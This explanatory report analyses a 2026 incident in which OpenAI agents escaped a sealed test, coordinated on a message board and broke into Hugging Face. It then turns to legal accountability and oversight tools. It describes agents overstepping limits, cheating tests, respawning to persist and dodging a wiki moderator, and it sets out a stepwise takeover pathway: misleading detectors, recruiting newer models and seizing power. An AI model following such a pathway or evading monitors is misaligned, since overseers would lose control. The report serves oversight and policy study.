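Agents can't run without computers, and large models need expensive chips that are in short supply. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues more generally that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

For the July group, the objection is largely correct. Each agent had a fixed budget, and Cotra told Patel that during the week she studied, the agents apparently lacked permission to launch more. Whatever stopped so many of them on 12 July slowed the attack more than anything Hugging Face had done by then.

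But the people who want to shut the agents down may not control the computers they run on. Hugging Face couldn't switch off OpenAI's computers, and at first it didn't know that OpenAI was involved. Even on its own servers, deleting the intruder's programs wasn't enough. Patel quotes Hugging Face's technical report, which describes a "self-respawning fleet across 11 nodes" (a node is one machine in a cluster). Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild one of its core clusters. Respawning programs can preserve an intruder's access, but they can't plan an attack without a model to direct them, so the group was still far from being able to survive without OpenAI's computers.

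A group might survive longer if it could launch its own agents. The shortage of chips would make that difficult in most places, since somebody would probably notice the missing computing capacity or the bill. The new agents would be easiest to hide inside an AI company, where staff already run tens of thousands of agents at a time. Patel also worries about poorly secured computers elsewhere, but neither he nor Cotra claims to know whether current agents could keep running undetected.

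### Would different models join forces?

Some evidence suggests that different models don't readily work together. In Tan and colleagues' quiz, a Gemma copy and a Qwen copy rarely chose the same page title. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test that led other models to cheat. A group with models from several companies might therefore include some that refuse to cooperate.

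Nearly all the agents involved in the July attack were copies of one OpenAI model. A developer can launch thousands of copies, so a dangerous group doesn't need outside allies. Patel compares such copies to "one guy" and thinks independent models could provide a check, since one might report what the others were doing. Cotra doubts that openly available models could restrain the strongest private ones, which she expects to remain far more capable.

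Albergotti (2026) argues in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* that the hope of using friendly AI against rogue AI "came up short" when the attack tested it. One attack on a company that didn't know who was attacking it is weak evidence for such a general conclusion.

In the gradual version, different models only need to trade with one another, which their owners would encourage. The models don't have to form an alliance.

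### How close did the July agents come to a takeover?

Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating publicly known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This was her personal view, not that of METR or the other investigators, and the official investigation didn't assess how close the agents had come to a takeover.

The 50 per cent describes how far agents seem to have moved, from cheating alone on a test to attacking a company together, and how much further they would have to go. It is not a probability. Cotra thinks that within six months the most capable agents will probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without the company's knowledge or monitoring. She did not predict a takeover in that time.

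She then describes how the hidden agents could seize power through the AI company itself. They disable or mislead the systems that might detect them. They recruit newer models or tamper with their training, while the company hands over more of its research to AI. By the time governments and armies depend on these models, the hidden group controls how the models are developed and can seize power. The table compares these steps with what agents did in July.

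| Step | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Coordinate without permission | About 1,200 agents did so |
| Take control of company systems | Agents gained administrator access to a cluster on 19 July |
| Launch unmonitored agents | Not seen from 7 to 13 July; agents may have had the necessary access later |
| Hide from people for months | No sustained attempt, and the 19 July agents were easy to notice |
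| Bring newer models into the group | No known attempt |
| Control governments or armies | Nothing close to this |

The table doesn't show whether the 50 per cent figure is right, because nobody knows how hard the remaining steps are. Cotra thinks each step could lead to the next once agents have a secure foothold. If hiding for months or influencing a new model's training is much harder than breaking into a server, agents still have most of the way to go.

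Critics object to the claim for different reasons. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that basic engineering could have prevented the attack. She thinks talk of autonomous machines lets OpenAI avoid responsibility and makes its products look powerful. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom quotes a commentator named Buckley, via Live Science, as saying that the models "didn't develop their own agenda". Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, questions whether the agents were plotting, since their "reasoning" is text that a model produced in response to prompts.

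Khlaaf is probably right that better engineering would have stopped this attack. But Cotra told Axios that relying on secure test environments alone is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for new holes if they still tend to cheat. They disagree mainly about whether ordinary security can keep up with future models, and one preventable failure isn't enough evidence to decide that.

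Buckley's description fits the evidence, since the agents were trying to pass a test and had no grievance against Hugging Face. It doesn't refute Cotra, because the takeover she describes could begin with agents that are only trying to cheat more effectively. Newport's caution about the agents' written reasoning is also sensible, but the agents often wrote what they were about to do. Cotra defends describing agents as having goals by citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that it makes sense to attribute intentions to something if this helps to predict its behaviour. People already talk this way about companies, and Jørgensen and colleagues' test rests on a similar idea.

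The Foundation for American Innovation takes a calmer view. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow, it calls the attack a "normal accident", the kind of failure that complex technology inevitably produces. The Morris worm led to a national computer emergency team, and the foundation hopes that AI accidents will lead to similar institutions. This optimism is reasonable as long as people notice the accidents and can recover from them. Cotra fears that the next group might hide itself well enough that nobody learns anything until it's too late.

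She finds the July agents' lack of interest in people the most comforting part of the case, but doesn't expect it to last. They planned around an automated grader because they had read about one. She thinks that if they had read that people check the transcripts, as METR's staff do, they might have put the same effort into deceiving those people. They could have watched the company's internal messages for signs of suspicion and told one another when to keep quiet. The agents on the German wiki had already taken a small step towards evading oversight when they made backups to get round a moderator.

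## Who can be held to account for what a group of agents does?

To hold someone to account for harm that a group of agents causes, an investigator has to establish which agent acted, which of its acts caused the harm, and which person or organisation must answer for it. A company's logs may show which agent sent an email without showing whether the email caused the harm. Even a complete explanation of the harm may not reveal anyone who did something wrong.

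An agent itself can't usefully be held to account. Reid and colleagues note that agents' identities are transient and that deterrents such as dismissal or liability don't apply to them. A company can end a run and start an identical copy a second later, so accountability has to reach a person or an organisation. When one company runs all the agents, outsiders can usually identify who is accountable if they can get the evidence. When the agents belong to several firms, a victim may have every record and still have no good claim against anyone.

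### Which agent acted?

Any agent could post under any name on the message board that OpenAI's agents used in July, so names did not reliably identify who wrote a message. But Wijk and colleagues had the agents' transcripts, which record what each agent did. They picked 100 messages at random, excluding files, and searched the transcripts for the action that created each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

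If all or nearly all of a sample of 100 messages can be traced to known agents, the share of all messages that came from known agents is unlikely to be below 95 per cent. Even if that share were 97 per cent, all 100 would be traced successfully only about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The researchers who found the posts on the German wiki had no transcripts. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher, but anyone can choose such a name. A better clue was that visitors with links to known OpenAI addresses looked at the wiki, and the agents' activity then stopped abruptly. The researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had found the posts and shut the agents down. This was a reasonable guess about the company, but the researchers couldn't tell from this evidence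 which model the agents ran or what instructions they had. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it.

Even inside one company, staff may be able to identify an agent but not the person it was working for. Reid and colleagues describe three ways this happens. Several people's agents may share one account, an agent may serve several people without recording whose request it is carrying out, or the company may never have linked the agent to an owner. They say existing identity standards can solve all three problems, so a company that can't name its own agent's owner is mostly responsible for that failure.

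Knowing who was involved in an incident doesn't establish who is responsible for it. Shapira and colleagues distinguish an agent's owner, who sets it up and controls its permissions, from the provider of its model and anyone else who talks to it. A stranger asked the agent Ash to reset its email, but the research team had let Ash run any command on its machine, and the provider had trained a model that deferred to someone without authority. The logs show what Ash and the people around it did, but not how much blame each party deserves.

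### Which act caused the harm?

Researchers have begun to automate the search for the act that made a group fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define what to look for. Let τ be the record of a run, and let Z be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace one agent's mistaken act with a correct one, adjust the later steps accordingly, and call the new record τ′. The mistake is a decisive error if

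Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If a run contains several decisive errors, the definition selects the earliest.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table from the web. At step 16, another agent made the decisive error by overlooking *Demon Slayer*, in tenth place, and counting the eleventh film as part of the top ten. At step 19, the group answered five, when the correct answer was six.

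Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When, with 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, to test whether software can find such errors. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the decisive errors, or about 27 minutes per failure. Language models did badly at first, but newer methods that trace how work passed between agents do much better. Deng and colleagues map which steps used earlier results and follow suspicious ones through the map. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and works backwards through the handoffs.

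| Test | Best result or method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Zhang and colleagues, May 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | Deng and colleagues, October 2026 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When | Luo and colleagues, November 2026 | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| Who&When Pro, with planted errors | Deng and colleagues, October 2026 | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| LongRCA, averaging 156 steps per record | Luo and colleagues, November 2026 | 52.3% | 23.6% |

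The improvement since 2025 is real, though the table slightly exaggerates it. Luo and colleagues told their program the correct answer to each Who&When task, while the 2025 figures average runs with and without the answer. The 80 per cent on planted errors is also less impressive than it looks, because planted errors are evidently much easier to find than natural ones. With the same underlying model, simply reading the whole record at once found the right step 18 per cent of the time on the original benchmark and 70 per cent on the planted errors. The last row is more relevant to a real investigation, and many of the July agents' transcripts were far longer than those records.

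Experts also disagree about which step was decisive. *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, a 2026 benchmark paper, measured agreement between annotators on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of 289 failures, three experts disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60 per cent of cases. One expert might think that an agent should have searched the web first, while another thought it could start by writing code. In, Kim and colleagues conclude that many failures have several valid explanations, and that software scores badly at attribution partly because most benchmarks accept only one. It will therefore often be impossible to identify a single culprit from a log.

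Some failures have no decisive error. If a thousand agents overload a server by repeating dropped requests, correcting any one of them would not prevent the overload. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and say that an investigator can attribute the outcome only to all the participating agents together. Other failures have more than one decisive error. If one agent reads private records and another emails them to an outsider, correcting either act would prevent the leak, and the rule assigns blame to the agent that read the records only because it acted first.

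### Three firms and a ruined shipment

An investigator can explain a loss completely and still find nobody at fault. In an invented case, a cheesemaker keeps £100,000 of cheese in a refrigerated warehouse. The warehouse's agent moves pallets to an unrefrigerated loading bay shortly before a lorry is due. The haulier's agent postpones collections when the bay is crowded. A supermarket's agent places its next order earlier when deliveries are late.

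One hot afternoon, a lorry breaks down. The supermarket's agent orders more cheese, the warehouse's agent fills the bay, and the haulier's agent postpones more collections. By evening the cheese has spoiled. Each firm has tested its own agent, but none knows the rules that the other firms' agents follow. Changing any one of the three rules would have saved the cheese.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging each person by what they contributed, what they knew or should have known, and whether they had a real choice. He rejected blaming whoever is in charge, because that may punish someone who could not have prevented the harm,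 and blaming the whole organisation, because that ignores differences between the people in it.

By that standard, the engineers who wrote the three rules have a good excuse. A manager who connected an agent to two other firms' systems without asking how those systems would react has a weaker one. The managers at the other firms may have been just as careless, but that doesn't make this manager less responsible.

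Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She identified three other obstacles to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them. One of her remedies was strict liability, under which a producer must pay for harm from a defect even if it took every reasonable precaution. The victim then doesn't have to find a careless person among the many hands.

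When many people contribute to a harm, there may be too many candidates for blame, but Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be none. We normally hold people responsible for a machine because they can know what it will do and control it. A machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict, and it would be unfair to blame them for what they couldn't control. On this view, it makes no sense to blame the machine either, so nobody is responsible for the harm.

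In *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that there is a responsibility gap. If a designer, a manufacturer or a regulator was careless, we can blame them for that, even though they didn't choose the particular harm. If nobody was careless, the harm was blameless, so no blame is missing. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), Deborah Johnson argues instead that a gap would result from human choices, because people can decide in advance who must answer for a machine.

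Hindriks and Veluwenkamp are convincing about blame, since we don't look for a culprit when lightning strikes a barn. But the cheesemaker has still lost £100,000, and somebody has to bear the loss. Johnson's reply is more useful, because a rule can require a firm to pay whether or not it is to blame. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend that a company name the person accountable for each system beforehand, instead of searching for a decisive actor afterwards.

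The firms' excuse also gets weaker with time. Researchers have now published many warnings that agents can react to one another in harmful loops. A firm that connects its agent to strangers' agents in 2026 can hardly say that the general danger was unknown, even though nobody could have predicted this particular loop.

### What a victim can claim

The law of agency makes people and companies answer for those who act on their behalf, but it doesn't treat AI agents as agents. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, holds that a computer program is a tool of whoever uses it and can't be an agent in the legal sense. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024, when it made Air Canada pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund. The airline had argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

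This works well when an agent makes a false statement or a bad bargain for its user. It helps the cheesemaker much less, because each firm must answer for what its own agent did, and moving a pallet or postponing a lorry is lawful. It is also less clear whose tool an agent is when it acts on another firm's request. Reid and colleagues describe a "confused deputy", an agent that has permission to do something and does it for another agent that lacks that permission.

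To win a negligence claim, the victim must show that a defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss of a foreseeable kind. The exact sequence of events doesn't have to be foreseeable. OpenAI would struggle to argue that the July attack was unforeseeable, since its staff had already seen agents use a message board and break into an internal system. The three firms in the cheese case have a stronger defence, because the claim fails against all of them if each took the precautions that were normal in its trade.

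Courts have sometimes helped victims who couldn't tell which of several defendants hurt them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California fired carelessly in the direction of a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The court held both hunters liable unless one could prove he hadn't caused the injury. This rule could help the victim of two careless firms whose agents can't be told apart, but it wouldn't help the cheesemaker, because no firm in that case was careless. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 that would have made some fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

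Product liability doesn't require carelessness. A revised EU directive, which member states must bring into national law by 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI. It covers products that go on sale or into service after that date. Several of its rules suit groups of agents:

- To decide whether a product is defective, a court must consider its ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use with it.
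- If the case is so technically complex that proof is excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely.
- If several manufacturers are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them.

Only individuals can claim, and damage to property used only for business doesn't count, which rules out both the cheesemaker and Hugging Face. If a similar loop between three household agents froze a family's pipes, the family could claim, but it would have to show that at least one agent was defective. Each manufacturer could reply that its agent was safe and that only the combination was dangerous. A manufacturer can also escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may limit this defence.

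The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that supply or use AI, and regulators can fine companies that break them, but the Act doesn't compensate victims. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks from those models, which could include some risks from groups of agents. But if three firms' ordinary systems each comply separately, the Act doesn't clearly make any firm responsible for what the systems do together.

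The cheesemaker would probably turn first to its contract with the warehouse, which may specify who pays for spoiled goods. Someone without a contract, such as a neighbour with drains blocked by the rotting cheese, would have to rely on the general law.

### High prices without an agreement

Pricing agents can harm customers even when nobody breaks the law. US antitrust law forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and EU law forbids agreements and "concerted practices". Sellers who each watch the market and decide independently to keep their prices high haven't agreed to anything. Courts tolerate this partly because it is hard to say what a seller should do instead. A judge would have to order the seller to ignore its rivals' prices or decide what the right price is.

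How the agents came to charge the same price therefore matters more than the price itself.

| What happens | Likely position under US federal law |
|---|---|
| Managers agree on prices and use software to carry out the plan | An ordinary illegal cartel |
| Competitors knowingly use one service to pool secret data and align their prices | Potentially illegal, if a court finds an agreement |
| Agents message one another and settle on a price | Courts may well find an agreement, but have little precedent |
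| Agents learn separately that price cuts don't pay | Generally legal |

The first row has a clear precedent. In 2015, US prosecutors charged David Topkins, who had agreed with other poster sellers on Amazon to fix prices and had written code to do it. Most of the pricing experiments belong in the last row, because the agents kept prices high without exchanging messages. Even with a complete record of the agents' prices and reasoning, an enforcer could still have no agreement to prosecute.

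Using the same software isn't enough to prove an agreement. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled against Las Vegas hotel guests who had sued over software that recommended room prices. Each hotel had licensed the software independently, and the court held that this didn't restrain trade.

Two state laws narrow the gap. A California law in force since January 2026 covers pricing algorithms that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data. It forbids using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy or pressuring anyone to adopt its recommendations, and it makes lawsuits harder to dismiss early. New York's 2025 law on rents goes further, treating landlords as having made an unlawful agreement if they knowingly or recklessly follow software that combines several landlords' data to recommend rents.

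California's definition might even cover four sellers that use copies of the same language model. But a claimant would still have to prove a conspiracy or pressure, and agents can learn separately to keep prices high without either. To cover such agents, lawmakers would have to regulate pricing methods or the prices themselves. Those rules might also apply to sellers whose prices rise together because their costs did.

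### Official responses to the 2026 incidents

The first obstacle to official action was finding out what had happened. Nolan reports that no US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. In the EU, providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two. On 7 September, the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki incident, but wouldn't say when. US Representative Pat Ryan said that he and his colleague Greg Casar had asked OpenAI after the July attack whether there were similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer.

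The policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared the outside review of the July attack to a plane-crash inquiry that starts after the wreckage is gone. David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, told Nolan that groups that do such reviews depend on the companies they investigate for continued access. Neither criticism shows that Wijk and colleagues got the facts wrong, but a regulator or court would want evidence that doesn't depend on OpenAI's permission.

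Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed the first lawsuit on 29 September and argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The suit asks the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

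Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains the legal theory behind the suit. California's computer crime law forbids knowingly accessing a computer system without permission or causing someone else to do so. A state law in force since January bars a defendant that developed or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", so OpenAI can't defend itself by saying that the agents did the hacking. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

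The January law removes one defence, but defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was partly at fault. LASST must also show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". Its complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control before the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI's own account supports part of this, but OpenAI could have known that its agents were misbehaving without knowing that they would attack another company. A negligence claim would fit these facts better, because it depends on what OpenAI should have known.

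In November, California also sued OpenAI over the attack. The company complained that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

The European Commission has moved more slowly. In October its AI Office sent questions to OpenAI about Hugging Face and to Anthropic about a Claude model that had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), summarising a Bloomberg report, says formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to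 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

The companies may argue that the AI Act doesn't apply. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about what it covers. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI intended its test to be sealed, but its agents reached real companies, and it is unclear whether an accidental escape ends the exemption. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

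The exemption may also apply differently to the two models used in the July attack. Most of the agents ran an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release, but some ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released. If Sol was already on the European market in July, the exemption would be harder to apply to the agents that ran it.

### One company or several?

When one company runs every agent, the difficulty in assigning responsibility is mostly a lack of evidence. OpenAI's records tied almost all the activity on the board to particular runs, and it owned the agents and could have stopped them. Many employees were involved, but a victim can sue the company without identifying which of them should have reported the problem. LASST could still lose because of the wording of one statute, but that would not mean that nobody was responsible. The bigger danger is that the public will never learn of the next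 incident, or will learn only what the company chooses to disclose.

When several firms are involved, the responsibility gap exists but is narrower than Matthias's argument suggests. If one firm was careless, a court can hold it liable for negligence. If the firms have contracts with one another and with the victim, they can agree in advance who pays. A victim is most likely to have no remedy when each firm took reasonable care, no single product was defective, and no contract covers the loss. Customers who pay more because pricing agents separately learned to avoid price cuts are already in a similar position, and better records wouldn't help them.

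On the open internet, a victim may be unable to find out who was involved, let alone who was careless. Outsiders could post as other people's agents on Moltbook, and no company like OpenAI had transcripts of every run. If several accounts there had persuaded an agent to empty its owner's bank account, the owner might have known only their usernames.

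## What would it take to oversee the group, and does it work?

Oversight requires seeing how agents interact, noticing trouble in time and being able to stop it. A failure in any one of these can make the other two useless. If each worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three would work at once only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). OpenAI had records of the July attack and the power to end it, but the people who could end it didn't find out in time.

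A company that runs every agent in a group can do most of this with existing tools, although there is little evidence of how well they work against a group that misbehaves. Firms whose agents meet in a shared market have to build oversight together. On the open internet, much of the oversight has only been proposed. The table is based on the measures Reid and colleagues list for each setting.

| | One company | Several firms with shared rules | Open internet |
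|---|---|---|---|
| **See** | Log every agent's messages and actions | Join each firm's signed records into one log | Log your own agent's side |
| **Notice** | Monitor the whole group | Monitor the whole market | Monitor your own agent |
| **Stop** | Shut down every agent | Pause the market or suspend a member | Withdraw your own agent |

### Testing the whole group first

Testing can find some problems before a group starts real work. Reid and colleagues recommend assembling the agents as the company will deploy them and running them in a sandbox for many rounds. Testers begin with a few agents that can do very little, then add more agents and permissions. They also deliberately introduce faults, such as corrupting a message or switching off a helper, to see whether the group contains the fault or amplifies it. Testers who tried faults of several sizes could have found the point at which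 repeated requests overwhelm a server.

Group tests reveal behaviour that tests of single agents would miss. Anthropic told several agents to convert the same program, each to a different programming language. Each instruction was reasonable by itself, but with every model tested the agents soon began to sabotage one another's work. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model. Agents running Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs, but most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled.

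In another test, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Some agents checked the queue 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117 of them.

It is harder to know whether a group that passes its tests will behave well afterwards. Agents adapt to one another, and two runs with the same starting point can end differently, so testers need many repeats. The resources required rise steeply with the number of agents. Agents may also behave differently when they think a situation isn't real. Anthropic tested two newer models in a simulated copy of an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real systems. The newer models did harm less often, and when they did, they had first stated that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the result to the real world.

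When the agents belong to several firms, no firm can test the whole system alone. The firms can test their agents together, which requires an agreement and a shared sandbox, or each can build imitations of the others' agents, which may not be realistic. The cheesemaker's three firms might have discovered their loop in a joint test if someone had thought to simulate a late lorry. Researchers are developing shared test environments, but so far these are mostly proposals.

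Companies should also check the tasks they give to agents, because impossible exercises led to the July attack and a faulty grader made cheating easy at Google DeepMind. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026 and reviewed them, flagging more than 10 per cent for problems such as broken tasks, misconfigurations and opportunities for reward hacking. Fixing these problems removes a reason to cheat, even when no one is overseeing the agents.

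### Seeing what passes between agents

Overseers can see interactions more easily if agents have one good place to communicate. In the Fermat experiment that Martin describes, each agent could reach the outside only through a gateway, which passed its requests to the model, the code repository and the shared database. Anthropic therefore had a single point through which all the team's messages had to travel. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had no official channel and turned a software package service into a message board.

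A shared channel can also help agents do their work. Anthropic's first attempts to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The company solved this by moving them to a platform that showed which parts of the proof were still open.

Logging messages isn't enough, though, because agents can coordinate without sending any. Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight agents as sellers. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. An overseer who read only messages would have caught the explicit agreement but missed the price matching, so someone also has to watch the prices.

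Free-form messages cause other problems, because an agent may guess missing details. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company's chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on in plain text, and a booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive based at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the agents had to use a form, the booking could not go ahead until someone filled in the departure airport and cabin class. Such forms also give overseers a fixed place to check and record what agents hand to one another. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents, though this figure doesn't show how many of those failures forms would prevent.

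A group of agents can go wrong even when its overseers can see everything it does. In mid-2025, agents in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the nonprofit Sage, were organising an event. An agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked a Claude agent to look it up. The Claude agent created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people kept telling them it wasn't real. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with who made it and on what evidence, so agents can tell a real record from an empty one.

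### Tying an agent to its operator

A log is much less useful if nobody knows whose agents appear in it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed that agents attach identifiers to some of their actions, such as purchases. An identifier could show only that an AI agent is involved, or it could point to a particular agent and a card with details of its user, developer and tools.

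The identifier makes someone answerable only if it also leads to a person or company. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this identity binding. Someone checks who the operator is and links that identity to the agent. The paper compares this with a car's number plate, which lets the authorities find the driver through a registry. The operator's name doesn't have to be public. If an agent cheated a customer, the customer could report its identifier, and a trusted registry could reveal the operator to a court.

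Payment companies have begun to put part of this into practice. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some cardholders authorise an agent to buy things for them. The shop, its bank and the card issuer can each tell that an agent made the purchase. Reid and colleagues report that Visa and Stripe launched similar systems over the same period. These systems show that identifiers are practical when a payment company can insist on them, but not that identifiers reduce harm.

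Identifiers would do less on a site that accepts anonymous posts. Chan and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that an identifier is useful only if others recognise it. The German wiki's moderator could have contacted OpenAI if the site had required a verified identifier, but a small site has little reason to build such a system on its own. An identifier also doesn't reveal whether an agent is behaving well, so knowing exactly whose agents were on its message board didn't tell OpenAI how they were behaving.

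### Noticing in time

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that agents can record their own activity automatically, which people rarely do, but that they act too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. Overseers therefore need automatic checks, either before an action or soon after it. Anthropic used both in the Fermat experiment. Checking beforehand can block a harmful command, but the decision has to be immediate. A later review can cover more of what the team was doing, but the damage may already be done.

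Automatic checks work best for clear rules, such as a spending limit. Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that monitors combine information from many agents to catch problems that depend on the group. For example, a thousand agents moving money quickly at the same time could cause a crash, even though one agent doing so may be harmless. A monitor could raise an alarm if sellers' prices began to move together, but someone would then have to investigate, because prices also move together when everybody's costs rise.

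False alarms soon become a burden for reviewers as a group grows. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 1,000 actions a day, and its monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless actions. The monitor will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. If a reviewer can properly check 100 alarms a day, the company needs ten reviewers for the false alarms alone, and 100 if it runs ten times as many agents.

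Asking people to approve each action has similar limits. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Approvals therefore matter more, but users of its coding tool approved about 93 per cent of requests, and Anthropic considers the method fallible. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that people were careless.

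Reid and colleagues suggest a better test, which is to slip known bad requests into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers approve 15 of 20 bad requests, their approval of the real requests is little evidence that those are safe. The company can also measure how long reviewers spend on each request and set a maximum workload. When requests exceed it, the company slows the agents down or adds reviewers. Low-risk actions that are easy to undo can go through automatically, which leaves reviewers more time for the rest.

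Reviews after the fact can cover a great deal of material. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had found three serious incidents, and in September that a second search, of about 481 million, had found a fourth. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended this kind of review to most of its other internal use of frontier agents. Software can evidently find incidents in collections too large for any team to read, but a search weeks later can't prevent the harm.

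### Reporting what went wrong

A firm may see only a small part of a failure that began elsewhere. The German wiki's moderator deleted the agents' posts as spam, but that didn't alert OpenAI. Reid and colleagues propose that firms in a shared market agree to report incidents to one another, so that each doesn't have to discover the same problem separately.

Several public databases collect AI incidents, but they mostly record harm that has already become public. Companies have little reason to publish the failures they catch themselves, though these may be the most useful to others. For example, a firm might notice its agents relying on one another's guesses, fix the problem and never mention it. The EU's duty to report serious incidents would probably not cover such a failure.

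Anthropic has tightened its rules for outside organisations that test its models. According to eSecurity Planet, these organisations must check that the test is sealed off before every evaluation, keep security tests offline by default and monitor the models continuously. The rules address the mistake that let Anthropic's models reach real systems. They depend on contracts with known partners, so they can't protect anyone from agents whose operators have no such contract.

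### Stopping the group

Limits on numbers and speed reduce the damage a group can do before anybody reacts. If N agents each take r actions a minute, and people need t minutes to notice a problem and stop it, the group takes

N × r × t

actions in the meantime. With 1,000 agents, ten actions a minute and a delay of half an hour, that is 300,000 actions. Halving any of the three numbers halves the total. A company can easily cap the number of agents and their speed in advance, while the delay depends on people who may be asleep.

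Reid and colleagues also recommend giving each agent a time limit, so that it stops even if everyone forgets about it. The July attack offers some accidental evidence that this helps, since activity fell sharply once many of the agents had stopped. But the remaining agents still did damage, so stopping most of a group may not be enough.

To stop the whole group, overseers need to find every agent, including those that other agents have launched. In a recursive shutdown, an agent that receives the order to stop passes it to its helpers, which pass it to theirs. This depends on a complete record of which agent launched which. In 2024, Chan and colleagues warned that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created another one. A company can keep such a record on its own computers by letting agents launch helpers only through a central service that lists them, but this doesn't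 cover helpers that run elsewhere.

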